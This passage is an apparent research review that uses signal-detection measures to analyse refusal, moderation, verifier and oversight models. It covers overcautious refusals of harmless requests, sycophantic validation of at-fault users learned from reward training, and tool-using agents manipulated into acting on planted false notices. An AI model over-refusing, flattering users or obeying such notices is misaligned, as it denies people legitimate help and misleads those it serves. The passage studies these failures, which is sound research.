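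The study counts a miss when a model responds to a dangerous request by declining and offering a safe alternative ("safe help") or by asking a clarifying question. Clarify prompts raised the share of clarifying questions from 32% to 47% across all the study's tasks, which could lower the detection rate without the model giving any harmful help. The low d′ of 2.28 under clarify prompts may therefore come from this counting rule rather than from trouble telling safe requests from unsafe ones. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, labeled the responses without seeing the requests. A person who checked 105 of the labels agreed with 72, and most of the disagreements involved safe help.

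The study's three commercial models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, received only 28 to 30 requests each because of the cost. Eight of the 28 requests shared by all 13 models are unsafe, so changing one response to an unsafe request moves the detection rate under a given prompt by 12.5 percentage points. The d′ values of 4.08 for Gemini and 2.88 for Claude are therefore weak evidence that Gemini discriminates better. The finding about prompts doesn't depend on these three models. Among the other ten, prompt type had a partial η² of .360 for c and .063 for d′.

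All these values assume that the evidence varies equally among safe and unsafe requests. If it varied a quarter more among the unsafe ones, lowering c by 0.25 would by itself lower the calculated d′ by about 0.06. That is too small to change the result of the prompt comparison. But the distortion grows in proportion to the shift in threshold, and other experiments have produced much larger shifts.

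### Changing what the model reads before it decides

A refuse prompt is meant to make a model stricter, but other text can move the model's threshold without anyone intending it. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) tested models that check step-by-step solutions to maths problems. In some trials, the context included an earlier exchange in which the model had checked and repaired a different solution. The table compares the checkers with and without that exchange.

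| Checker | Correct solutions called faulty | Faulty solutions caught | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 18.5% → 15.7% | 90.8% → 90.5% | 2.22 → 2.32 | −0.22 → −0.15 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 23.2% → 19.7% | 90.1% → 88.5% | 2.02 → 2.05 | −0.28 → −0.17 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 69.1% → 62.6% | 96.9% → 95.7% | 1.37 → 1.40 | −1.18 → −1.02 |

All three checkers became less likely to object. Mazaheri and Mazaheri repeated the test with five wordings of the instructions, and c rose in all 15 combinations of model and wording. Thirteen of those increases remained significant after correction for multiple testing, but none of the changes in d′ did. A neutral exchange of the same length didn't have this effect, so the effect depended on the earlier check and repair, not just on the extra text.

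The two researchers point out that their test for a change in d′ was half as sensitive as their test for a change in c, so the fact that they did not detect a change in d′ is weaker evidence than it looks. In Qwen3.6-27B, the estimated gain in d′ is larger than the rise in c. The result is clearer in a further run in which the two Qwen models reasoned before answering, where c rose by 0.09 and 0.06 and d′ changed by less than 0.01 in both.

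Greater leniency happened to help these checkers. Mazaheri and Mazaheri reviewed 50 of Ministral's false alarms by hand and judged 41 simply wrong, so leniency could remove many mistaken objections. When the Qwen models reasoned first, their false-alarm rates were already down to about 6%, and a similar shift toward leniency did not measurably improve their overall accuracy. Two Gemma models did not become more lenient, and one raised more false alarms. The researchers had set both aside because explicit instructions to be strict or lenient barely affected them.

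Mazaheri and Mazaheri also announced future repairs, for example by telling the models that another model would use their findings to fix the solution. These announcements had a different effect from having already done a repair. In the two Qwen models, every announcement that reliably changed d′ lowered it. Context can therefore make a checker less accurate, as well as stricter or more lenient.

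Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, report a shift in the other direction. They had five models oversee an assistant that recommends restaurants. In each of 19 tasks, the recommendation either met all of the user's criteria or broke one, and a customer review on the screen revealed any breach. The researchers varied the assistant's record of its own work, from no record to a long account in which it claimed to have checked each criterion.

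The overseers rejected more good recommendations when they saw a long and confident record. Averaged over the five models, false alarms rose from 39% to 60%, the criterion c fell from −0.94 to −1.58, and sensitivity (d′) rose from 2.42 to 2.68. Chen and colleagues conclude that the overseers became more suspicious but no less able to tell good recommendations from bad ones.

The numbers support the first half of that conclusion better than the second. The overseers caught 98.6% of the bad recommendations without a record and all of them with the longest record, a difference of about four judgements in 285. If detection had stayed at 98.6%, the same rise in false alarms would have lowered d′ to about 1.9. False alarms rose most in Qwen3-Next-80B, from 58% to 96%, and the published values of c imply that its d′ fell from about 2.2 to 0.7.

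That fall may not be real either. Once an overseer rejects every bad recommendation, a lower threshold can't raise its detection rate, so the calculated d′ drops as false alarms rise. To settle whether the longer record affected discrimination, the test would need errors hard enough that the overseers sometimes miss them.

The experiment also labeled each review with its restaurant's name in half of the trials. With the longest record, these labels cut Qwen3-Next-80B's false-alarm rate from 96% to 65%, and detection stayed high throughout the study. Without labels, the stated reason for about 60% of the overseers' wrongful rejections was that they couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. Even with labels, longer records raised false alarms in the three open-weight models, but not noticeably in Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

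The measured effect of warnings about misinformation depends heavily on which behaviour researchers measure. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave five models simulated tools for making payments, sending messages and changing calendars. The models received 196 false notices, such as a fake demand for payment, and a genuine counterpart to each from the same fictional organisation. A model first rated a notice's credibility, and then a user asked it to act. Acting on a false notice is a miss, and failing to act on a genuine one is a false alarm.

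| Model | Warning about misinformation | False notices acted on | Genuine notices acted on | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 75% | 96% | 1.08 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | 53% | 78% | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Gemma-2-9B | No | 83% | 99% | 1.37 | 1.64 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Yes | 79% | 97% | 1.07 | 1.34 |
| Gemma-2-27B | No | 72% | 99% | 1.74 | 1.45 |
| Gemma-2-27B | Yes | 52% | 92% | 1.35 | 0.73 |
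| Gemini-3.6-Flash | No | 29% | 89% | 1.78 | 0.34 |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | Yes | 7% | 48% | 1.43 | −0.76 |

The warning lowered the threshold for rejecting a notice in all four models. Gemini's misses fell from 29% to 7%, but the share of genuine notices it acted on also fell, from 89% to 48%. Discrimination fell by 0.30 to 0.39 across the four models. With 196 notices of each kind, any one of these falls could be due to chance, and if false notices varied a quarter more than genuine ones, the shift in threshold would explain about 0.24 of Gemini's fall of 0.35. Still, these results don't suggest that the warned models got better at choosing which notices to act on. The fifth model, Qwen3-14B, acted on nearly every notice with or without the warning.

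Kanaan and colleagues found that the same warning made the models' credibility ratings better at separating false notices from genuine ones, which suggests that it did not simply make the models more sceptical of every notice. But even without a warning, the models acted on 27% to 99% of the false notices that they had rated as untrustworthy, so their ratings did not determine their actions. A warning can apparently improve a model's ratings of notices and still only make the model more reluctant to act on them.

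### Changing the training

There is less evidence about training, and little of it isolates the effect of safety training. Developers usually mix safety training with training in conversation, reasoning and following instructions, then release one finished model.

Kanaan and colleagues trained for safety alone, fine-tuning two models on 249 false notices paired with refusals and 249 genuine ones paired with the right action. The tuned models acted less often on real scams and false claims that weren't in the training data, but they also lost some ability to complete legitimate tasks, one model more than the other. The protection was weaker when the models didn't have to rate a notice before acting.

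*How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2026) tested copies of OLMo-3-32B that its developer released after each stage of training. Each copy answered survey questions about values in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa. The table gives the results for 29 sensitive questions on topics such as religious tolerance and the acceptance of gay people. An accuracy of 1 means the model's answers match the average human response, and 0 means they are as far from it as the scale allows.

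| Stage completed | Questions refused | Accuracy of the answers given |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (learning from example responses) | 9.3% | 0.599 |
| Preference training | 18.6% | 0.670 |
| Final reinforcement learning | 35.7% | 0.667 |

Refusals nearly quadrupled and the remaining answers got no worse, which looks like a shift in threshold. However, the survey contains no harmful requests, so it shows that false alarms rose but not whether the model also refused more of what it should refuse. Without that, d′ can't be calculated. The accuracy scores also cover a different set of answers at each stage. If the model had started to refuse questions it would have answered badly, its remaining answers could look just as accurate even though it knew less.

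Zahraei and colleagues examined the probabilities that models assigned to possible answers at the moment of refusal. Across 26 models, these withheld answers were slightly closer to the human data than the answers the models gave freely, with an accuracy of 0.718 compared with 0.690. However, the two figures come from different questions, and the average advantage did not extend to the additional questions in a wider set of 222. The researchers also strengthened or weakened one pattern in a model's internal activity, which moved refusals from 0% to 100%. Removing the pattern led the model to give answers it had been withholding. These interventions are good evidence that a model's refusals and its knowledge of the answers can change separately, though they don't show how well the model distinguishes harmful questions from harmless ones.

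*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured both error rates before and after training. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B for empathy, not safety, and the model became more lenient. During training, it talked to simulated users and received a reward based on how each user felt at the end. Some users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The researchers varied the share of such users between 0% and 50% and kept the rest of the training the same.

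They then tested the models on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault. The poster was at fault in half of them. A miss here means telling a poster who was at fault that they weren't. Before training, the model missed 34% of the at-fault posters and cleared 61% of the others, a d′ of only about 0.7. Training without validation-seeking users left the miss rate at 34% to 36%. Each ten-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seeking users raised the miss rate by three or four points.

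With half of the users seeking validation, c was 0.46 higher when one judge model labelled the replies and 0.69 higher when another did. (The sign of c is reversed in Zhang and colleagues' paper, which counts endorsement as the response to detect.) The corresponding estimates of d′ rose by 0.12 and 0.06. If the evidence varied a quarter more among at-fault posters than among other posters, the change in threshold alone would raise the estimates by 0.10 to 0.15, so the true change in d′ may be a small gain or a small loss. Either would be small compared with the change in c.

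This is the best evidence that training can move a threshold while leaving discrimination about the same. The researchers changed a single ingredient, trained ten models and used two judges whose labels agreed closely with those of two human readers. The result also makes sense because the reward depended on users' feelings rather than on who was at fault, so it didn't favour a model that could tell the two kinds of poster apart. The model couldn't identify which users wanted validation, so it became more lenient towards all of them. Even at-fault posters who asked it to say directly if they were wrong received 11 points more endorsement, against 13 points for those who didn't ask.

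When Zhang and colleagues revealed each user's goal during training, the model endorsed users seeking validation at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with everyone else. It distinguished very well between users by what they wanted to hear, but its endorsements tracked whether they were at fault no better than before.

These d′ values each come from a single pair of rates. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, used graded answers instead. He asked models whether a person or an AI had written a German text, and recorded how much more probable they made the answer "AI" than "human". These scores give a whole ROC curve, and the area under it gives a d′ that doesn't depend on the model's threshold. He compared six base models, which had only been pretrained, with the finished versions their developers trained from them.

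Under identical prompts, the finished models had a lower d′ in 14 of 18 comparisons, by 0.34 on average (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56). For one of them, Apertus 1.5, d′ on textbook summaries fell from 0.43 to −0.04 with supervised fine-tuning and then stayed there. For several other models, d′ fell well below zero, meaning they scored the human texts as more AI-like than the AI texts, which a shift in threshold cannot cause. This would have been easy to miss in a study of yes-or-no answers, because in 23 of 36 conditions a model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts.

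Training had the opposite effect on another task. Several base models were poor at judging the truth of negated statements, such as one saying that a city is not in China, and their finished versions did much better. In both tasks, simple classifiers that Laubrock trained on the models' internal activity separated the two kinds of item well, even where the models' own answers didn't. Training mainly changed how the models' answers used information already present in that activity.

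He also added about 2,000 correctly labelled judgements of news texts to one model's fine-tuning data. Its answers then improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but it tended to rate human chat messages as more likely to be AI-written than those an AI had written. The features that indicated an AI author in news writing tended to indicate a human author in casual chat. A measured gain in discrimination can therefore depend on how closely the test resembles the training data.

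Laubrock's experiments also show that training can change how easily a threshold moves. He told the models that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. A perfect reasoner would shift its log-odds (the logarithm of the odds it gives to "AI") by 2.77 between the two statements. The base models shifted by 0.18 to 1.40, and five of the six finished models by 3.67 to 10.93. In the 14 comparisons where the answers varied enough to measure both c and d′, c moved reliably every time and d′ only three times. A finished model's threshold may therefore depend heavily on the prompt, and testing it before and after training with only one prompt would not show this.

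The same method could show how safety training changes refusals. Because the first token of a response largely determines whether a model refuses, researchers could record the probability of refusal for each harmful and harmless request, before and after safety training, and compare the two curves. None of these studies does so. The closest measurements are the before-and-after refusal rates of Xue and colleagues, which give only one operating point per model. If the evidence varied a quarter more among the harmless prompts than among the harmful ones, the large shift in threshold after training with general examples would raise the calculated d′ by about 0.7, more than the measured gain of 0.4. With the examples built from refusal triggers, the same difference in variation would account for only about 0.5 of the 1.3 gain, so a real improvement in discrimination is much more likely.

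## Flagging harmful content

Platforms use language models to moderate content by reading posts, prompts or other models' responses and flagging whatever breaks the rules. A false alarm blocks someone's acceptable content or adds to the queue for human reviewers, while a miss leaves harmful content up. Moderation also shows a model's judgement more directly than refusal does, because the model only has to classify the content as harmful or not.

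### Seven test sets and one question

To compare moderators on equal terms, Hu combined about 200 items from each of seven existing test sets into one task, Safety-Flag. Roughly half of the items were harmful.

| Test set | What the model judges | What counts as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | A prompt with a model's response | Any of 14 kinds of harm |
| XSTest | A prompt | An unsafe prompt rather than a safe look-alike |
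| Ethics | A described action | An immoral action |
| WildGuard | A prompt, sometimes worded to get past safeguards | A harmful prompt |
| Aegis | A prompt or an exchange | Anything unsafe under a detailed list of categories |
| ToxiChat | A user's query or a dialogue | Toxic content |
| ToxiGen | A statement about a social group | A toxicity rating of 4 or 5 out of 5 from human readers |

Every model got the same instruction and chose between option A, to flag the item, and option B, to leave it alone. Hu kept the original labels and had two stronger models relabel a sample of 150 items from six of the sets. Their labels closely matched the originals except on Aegis, so some of the apparent errors there may be matters of opinion.

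The table gives the results, with d′ and c again calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.7% | 24.9% | 84.7% | 2.26 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 86.4% | 2.25 | −0.23 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 9.7% | 19.4% | 85.6% | 2.16 | 0.22 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 82.7% | 2.05 | −0.42 |
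| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 26.1% | 79.5% | 1.67 | 0.20 |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 10.2% | 74.5% | 1.52 | −0.51 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 67.8% | 1.19 | 0.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 53.6% | 0.40 | −1.23 |

Llama-3.1-8B tends to flag harmless content, while OLMo-2-7B tends to miss harmful content. For example, Llama flagged someone's remark that coming out to their parents had been hard but freeing, and OLMo did not flag a demand to bar disabled children from public schools. Their thresholds for flagging are nearly two standard deviations apart, and neither model distinguishes harmful from harmless content well. Stronger models can reduce both kinds of error. GPT-5.4-mini had fewer false alarms and fewer misses than OLMo or Qwen2.5-7B, as did Qwen2.5-32B compared with Mistral-7B.

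Accuracy doesn't show much of this tradeoff, because on a balanced test a model can exchange misses for an equal number of false alarms and keep the same score. Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-4.1-mini have almost the same d′ and differ in accuracy by less than two points, but GPT-4.1-mini misses nearly three times as many harmful items as Qwen, which flags more than three times as many harmless ones. If 100 of every 10,000 posts on a platform were harmful, Qwen would catch 91 of them and flag about 1,840 harmless posts, while GPT-4.1-mini would catch 75 and flag about 560 harmless posts.

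The averages also hide differences between test sets. OLMo missed 94% of the harmful exchanges in BeaverTails but only 16% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest.

Some of these errors come from the format of the question. Hu swapped the answer letters on three of the test sets, so that A meant not flagging the item. Llama's average false-alarm rate on those sets fell from 88% to 37%, while its miss rate rose only from 7% to 11%. On Ethics, OLMo went from flagging 3% of the harmless actions and missing 80% of the harmful ones to flagging 73% and missing 2%. The swap had nothing to do with harm, but it shifted OLMo's c by about 2.7 standard deviations. Llama flagged too readily in both formats, but the 85% figure comes from just one prompt.

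### The cost of each moderator

Hu also estimated which of the open-weight models would be cheapest to use, with the formula

R = (1 − π) · FA + π · λ · Miss

Here π is the base rate, FA is the false-alarm rate, and λ is how many false alarms one miss is worth. Qwen2.5-32B has the lowest weighted error over most of the range. Gemma-2-9B has the lowest when harmful content is common and misses carry a large penalty. OLMo has the lowest when harmful content is rare (5% or less) and misses don't carry a large penalty.

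OLMo's advantage is of limited use because, by these average rates, flagging nothing beats OLMo wherever OLMo beats Qwen2.5-32B. If 1% of content is harmful and misses and false alarms are weighted equally, OLMo's weighted error is about 0.10, compared with 0.01 for flagging nothing. At the same base rate, Qwen2.5-32B does better than flagging nothing only when a miss is at least 20 times as bad as a false alarm. For GPT-4.1-mini, which has a lower false-alarm rate, the figure is about eight. These comparisons assume that each model keeps its default threshold, which a developer could change.

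### Guard models

A guard model is a language model trained specifically to classify content. Hu tested four of them on the same items except those in Ethics, because guards aren't meant to judge whether everyday actions are moral. In the table below, the rows for general-purpose models show Hu's results averaged over the same six sets.

| Model | Type | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed | d′ | c |
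|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | General | 82% | 9% | 0.41 | −1.13 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Guard | 4.8% | 34.5% | 2.06 | 0.63 |
| Gemma-2-9B | General | 28% | 8% | 2.02 | −0.41 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | Guard | 3.8% | 50.2% | 1.77 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | General | 20% | 9% | 2.20 | −0.26 |
| WildGuard 7B | Guard | 13.1% | 10.9% | 2.35 | −0.06 |
| Aegis 7B | Guard | 18.7% | 16.7% | 1.86 | −0.04 |

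All four guards raised fewer false alarms than the average general-purpose model, which flagged 33% of the harmless items. Llama-3.1-8B raises that average, and the other five models averaged about 23%. The guards don't have a similar advantage in missing fewer harmful items.

ShieldGemma, which Google built on Gemma 2, flagged far fewer harmless items than Gemma-2-9B, but it also missed half of the harmful ones. Its d′ is slightly lower, so its low false-alarm rate doesn't mean it is better at telling harmful items from harmless ones. Most of the difference between the two models is therefore in their thresholds for flagging. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four kinds of harm, so it misses most of what BeaverTails counts as harmful. A platform with a narrower policy might not count all of those as misses.

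Llama Guard 3 appears to distinguish harmful from harmless content much better than Llama-3.1-8B, but Llama-3.1-8B's trouble with the option letters exaggerates the gap, since the guard models answered in their own formats. WildGuard did best overall, though its training data, like Aegis's, overlap with one of the six test sets.

### Confidence and human review

A platform can escalate a moderation model's uncertain decisions to people, provided that the model is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong.

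Hu first checked calibration, or whether the models' confidence matched their accuracy. In a well-calibrated model, about 90% of decisions with 90% confidence are right. All six general-purpose models were overconfident, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy ranged from 13 percentage points for Qwen2.5-32B and OLMo to 37 for Llama. Good calibration doesn't imply good moderation, since OLMo was about as well calibrated as Qwen2.5-32B but missed more than half of the harmful items.

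Temperature scaling is a simple correction for overconfidence. If L is the model's log-odds in favour of flagging an item, the corrected probability is

P(flag) = 1 / (1 + e^(−L/T))

where the developer picks the constant T, the temperature, to fit a set of labelled items. The best values ranged from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama. With a T of 9, a stated confidence of 99% becomes about 62%. On new items, this correction made the calibration error between 2.8 and 6 times smaller.

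But temperature scaling changed none of the models' decisions. Dividing L by a positive number never changes its sign, so an item that was above 50% stays above 50%. The order of the items also stays the same, so the same ones look most doubtful. A developer gets better-calibrated probabilities but the same misses and false alarms.

Whether human review helps depends on that order. The next table shows a model's error rate on the items left to it after people take over the ones it is least confident about.

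| Model | No review | Least confident 20% reviewed | Least confident 50% reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 7.3% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 12.6% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.5% | 13.7% | 8.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.5% | 20.9% | 12.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 29.0% | 24.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4% | 43.3% | 33.2% |

Reviewing a fifth of the items nearly halves Qwen2.5-32B's error rate. OLMo's error rate barely changes, because its wrong answers often have high confidence scores. On a large platform, reviewing a fifth is still a lot of work, at 200,000 reviews for every million posts. The table doesn't account for reviewers' mistakes or separate misses from false alarms.

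Models can also state their confidence in words or numbers. When Hu asked for a rating from 1 to 10, the ratings were better calibrated than the probabilities of the option letters but less useful for picking out errors.

### Reasoning when few false alarms are allowed

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which usually improves their results on difficult problems. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) tested whether it also helps moderation models that must raise very few false alarms. They studied safety classification and the detection of hallucinations, here meaning answers that the supplied documents don't support. They ran each model with and without reasoning and recorded the probability it gave to the label "Unsafe", or to "FAIL" for a hallucination. They could then measure the detection rate at any cut-off for that probability.

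Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned on moderation examples, classified 80.6% of items correctly with reasoning and 76.9% without across nine safety benchmarks. Lynx-8B, an existing hallucination detector, was 83.0% accurate with reasoning and 71.9% without. But restricting false alarms changed the ranking.

| False-alarm rate allowed | Unsafe content detected, with reasoning | Unsafe content detected, without | Hallucinations detected, with reasoning | Hallucinations detected, without |
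|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.8% | 40.0% | 35.4% | 46.5% |
| 3% | 32.2% | 54.8% | 53.0% | 53.8% |
| 5% | 46.0% | 62.6% | 60.5% | 59.0% |

At a 1% false-alarm rate, a platform with 100 harmful posts in every 10,000 would flag 99 harmless posts whether or not the model uses reasoning. It would catch 40 of the harmful posts without reasoning and 14 with it.

This seems to happen because reasoning pushes probabilities to the extremes. Chegini and colleagues stopped the models after each token of reasoning and asked for a verdict. One model initially gave a request for a one-minute video script about making money with AI tools a 9% probability of being unsafe. As the model wrote about scams and vulnerable people, the probability rose to 99%. A harmless item at 99% has the same score as many harmful ones, so a cut-off high enough to avoid flagging it also misses many harmful items.

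The higher accuracy at the default cut-off doesn't necessarily mean better discrimination either. One can calculate both measures from the counts Chegini and colleagues published for two general-purpose models.

| Model | Reasoning | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | No | 12.9% | 30.5% | 1.64 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | 5.3% | 47.7% | 1.67 | 0.78 |
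| Qwen2.5-14B | No | 20.8% | 20.1% | 1.65 | −0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Yes | 11.3% | 28.3% | 1.79 | 0.32 |

Reasoning made both models less likely to flag content. Qwen2.5-14B also discriminated slightly better, and its accuracy rose from 79% to 82%. Llama's discrimination hardly changed and its accuracy fell from 80% to 78%, so reasoning doesn't always help, even on average. These results also cast doubt on Llama's d′ of 0.4 in Safety-Flag. A closely related model reached a d′ of 1.64 without reasoning, on different items and answering "Safe" or "Unsafe" instead of A or B.

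The pattern also has exceptions at strict false-alarm limits. On CovidQA, a set of questions about COVID-19, reasoning raised the share of hallucinations that QwQ-32B detected at a 1% false-alarm rate from 27% to 71%. Averaging the scores produced with and without reasoning worked well for hallucinations, where QwQ-32B detected 58% at that rate, compared with 52% without reasoning and 39% with it. Averaging worked less well for safety, where Qwen2.5-32B detected 33% of unsafe content with the combined score and 36% without reasoning.

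Asking models to state their confidence worked poorly at a low false-alarm rate. At a 1% false-alarm rate, QwQ-32B without reasoning detected an average of 10% of unsafe content using its stated confidence as the score, and 31% using the probability it assigned to the label. Models tend to repeat a few round numbers when stating their confidence, so there is no suitable place to set a strict cut-off.

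### Whether training caused the differences

The contrast between Llama and OLMo doesn't show how safety training affects a moderator, because the models also differ in their pretraining data and in many other ways.

Chegini and colleagues come closest to isolating that effect on a flagging task, because they tested Llama-3-8B before and after fine-tuning it on about 128,000 moderation examples. This training taught the model to label content, so it doesn't show what general safety training would do. Averaged over all thresholds, the model barely improved at telling safe content from unsafe, with the area under the ROC curve rising from 0.882 to 0.884 without reasoning and from 0.852 to 0.855 with it.

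At a 1% false-alarm rate, the training raised detection without reasoning from 32% to 40% but lowered detection with reasoning from 30% to 14%. Accuracy at the default threshold moved the opposite way, falling three points without reasoning and rising three points with it. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which version to use where false alarms must be rare.

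Researchers could test safety training in a similar way by giving Safety-Flag, with the option letters in both orders, to the copies of OLMo that its developer releases after each training stage.

### Who bears the false alarms

A moderation model with a tolerable average false-alarm rate can still direct most of its false alarms at particular people. In Safety-Flag, Llama flagged 94% of ToxiGen's harmless statements about social groups and Mistral flagged 61%, while Qwen2.5-7B flagged 12%. People who write about their own identity would have harmless posts flagged at very different rates depending on which of these models a platform used.

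Offensive words explain only some false alarms. In *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o about 78,000 comments that human readers had judged harmless. Roughly half of the comments it wrongly flagged contained no offensive term. GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged the comment "Yes you are." But in the full set, comments without an offensive term outnumbered those with one by more than five to one, so an offensive term still made a false alarm from GPT-4o about five times as likely.

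To find out what models associate with such short remarks, Wang and colleagues asked the models to imagine who had written each comment and in what situation. The imagined scenes leaned more towards politics, debate and conspiracy for comments the models had wrongly flagged than for those they had passed. The pattern was much weaker for racial topics. The researchers also tested the effect of topic directly, because an invented scene doesn't show how the model reached its verdict. They placed a phrase about a discussion before each of 5,000 harmless comments and varied only the subject of the discussion. Compared with a neutral phrase, mentioning Republicans raised the false-alarm rate by 1.2 percentage points in GPT-3.5 Turbo, 1.1 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.2 in GPT-4 Turbo. Mentioning Democrats raised it by at most 0.4 points.

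These effects are small. Because every comment was harmless, the experiment can't show whether political topics lower a model's threshold for flagging or make it worse at telling harmful comments from harmless ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that safety fine-tuning may over-penalise some themes and that pretraining data may cover topics unevenly, but they didn't test either explanation.

People who argue against hate often have to quote it, so classifiers can wrongly flag them too. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) reports that one older hate-speech classifier, built on the RoBERTa language model, flagged 18% of such counterspeech and missed 27% of actual hate. Another, a version of HateBERT, flagged 24% and missed 78%, so it was no better than chance at telling the two apart.

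Reclaimed slurs are harder still, since the same word can be an insult from an outsider and a sign of affection or pride within the group it once targeted. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight language models on 300 social media posts, each containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post, and about 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model were more accurate than a system that called every post reclaimed, and only when given definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use.

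WildGuard, the best guard in Hu's comparison, flagged every reclaimed post and nearly every derogatory one. Its developer designed it mainly for requests to AI systems, which may explain part of its failure to tell the two apart, but a platform that chose it for its Safety-Flag results would have no warning of this problem. Guards had no consistent advantage over the general-purpose models that Chance and Chang paired them with. ShieldGemma did better than Gemma 2, WildGuard did worse than its counterpart, and the other two pairs performed almost equally.

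Nearly all the systems did worst on the n-word, agreeing with community members no more than expected by chance. They did best on the b-word, whose reclaimed use is widespread among dominant groups. The errors would therefore disproportionately affect Black users.

Chance and Chang then added a sentence to ShieldGemma's policy stating that reclaimed language is not a violation. The average probability of a violation fell by 13 percentage points for reclaimed posts and by 6 for derogatory ones. In their interpretation, the model became more lenient overall, which raised the risk of missing real abuse, and did not get better at telling the two uses apart. The larger fall for reclaimed posts could reflect a small improvement in telling them apart, but average probabilities can't confirm or rule this out because they don't show how much the two groups of scores overlap.

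## Finding faults in code

A moderation model gives one verdict on each item, but a code reviewer usually writes several comments on the same piece of code, so one review can identify a real bug and report another that doesn't exist. Researchers can count the correct and incorrect comments, but they can't count the places where the reviewer was right not to comment, because a program has no fixed number of places where a bug could be. They therefore rarely report a false-alarm rate for this kind of review. Instead they report recall, the share of known bugs found, along with either precision, the share of comments that are correct, or a count of spurious comments. The measures d′ and c apply only where a reviewer accepts or rejects a whole piece of code.

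### CriticGPT

OpenAI trains ChatGPT partly on people's ratings of its answers, and those people overlook many bugs. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues describe CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to comment on ChatGPT's code so that raters could judge it better. One program it reviewed was supposed to open files only from a particular folder. CriticGPT correctly pointed out that a folder with a similar name would get past the check. The same review warned that opening a file in read mode could create vulnerabilities, which overstated a trivial point.

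To produce training data, contractors took code that ChatGPT had written, inserted subtle bugs, and described each bug as if they had caught it in review. They tested the bugs on an existing critic, and OpenAI asked them to use only those the critic missed in at least one of three attempts, though it did not strictly enforce this. They then compared several critiques of the altered code, rating each on whether it caught the inserted bug, whether it missed other serious problems, whether it contained nitpicks or invented bugs, and how good it was overall.

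OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the overall ratings, then trained the critic with reinforcement learning to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. The inserted bugs mattered because they gave raters something definite to check. Raters often disagreed about which of two critiques was better when they had no known bug to look for, and critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse.

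CriticGPT also searches for a good critique when it is in use. The search forces the model to start a comment by quoting part of the code, samples four continuations, keeps the two with the highest reward-model scores, and repeats this for four rounds. It then picks the best of the 28 candidates according to

score = reward + λ × number of quoted passages

A larger λ favours longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also contain more nitpicks and invented bugs. OpenAI can therefore change how readily the critic flags problems without retraining it.

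CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than contractors, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program. On bugs that raters had already found in ChatGPT's ordinary answers, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But CriticGPT also reported far more bugs that didn't exist. When contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them, their critiques were about as thorough as the model's and contained fewer spurious comments, though still more than those of contractors working alone. No setting of λ let the model alone combine thoroughness and accuracy this well, so the contractors were selecting comments better and not just making the critic more cautious.

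McAleese and colleagues found that models which invented more bugs also caught more real ones. A longer list of complaints is more likely to include any particular bug, but also more likely to include something false. Compared with the released version of ChatGPT, CriticGPT without the search seemed to trade one error for the other. It was more precise but could be less thorough on naturally occurring bugs, partly because it had learned to leave out kinds of error that contractors rarely inserted.

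OpenAI had trained the released ChatGPT with much more data and computing power than CriticGPT, so the researchers trained another version of ChatGPT on a scale closer to CriticGPT's. CriticGPT had higher precision and recall than that version on the naturally occurring bugs, so training on critiques improved its ability to tell real bugs from imagined ones.

Both test sets contain only faulty code, so they can't be used to measure how often CriticGPT would object to correct code. The closest evidence comes from ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which weren't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem in one of these answers, contractors who read its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters marked down 6% of the answers to a similar degree. CriticGPT therefore picked out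 bad answers better than chance, but about three-quarters of its objections didn't identify a serious problem.

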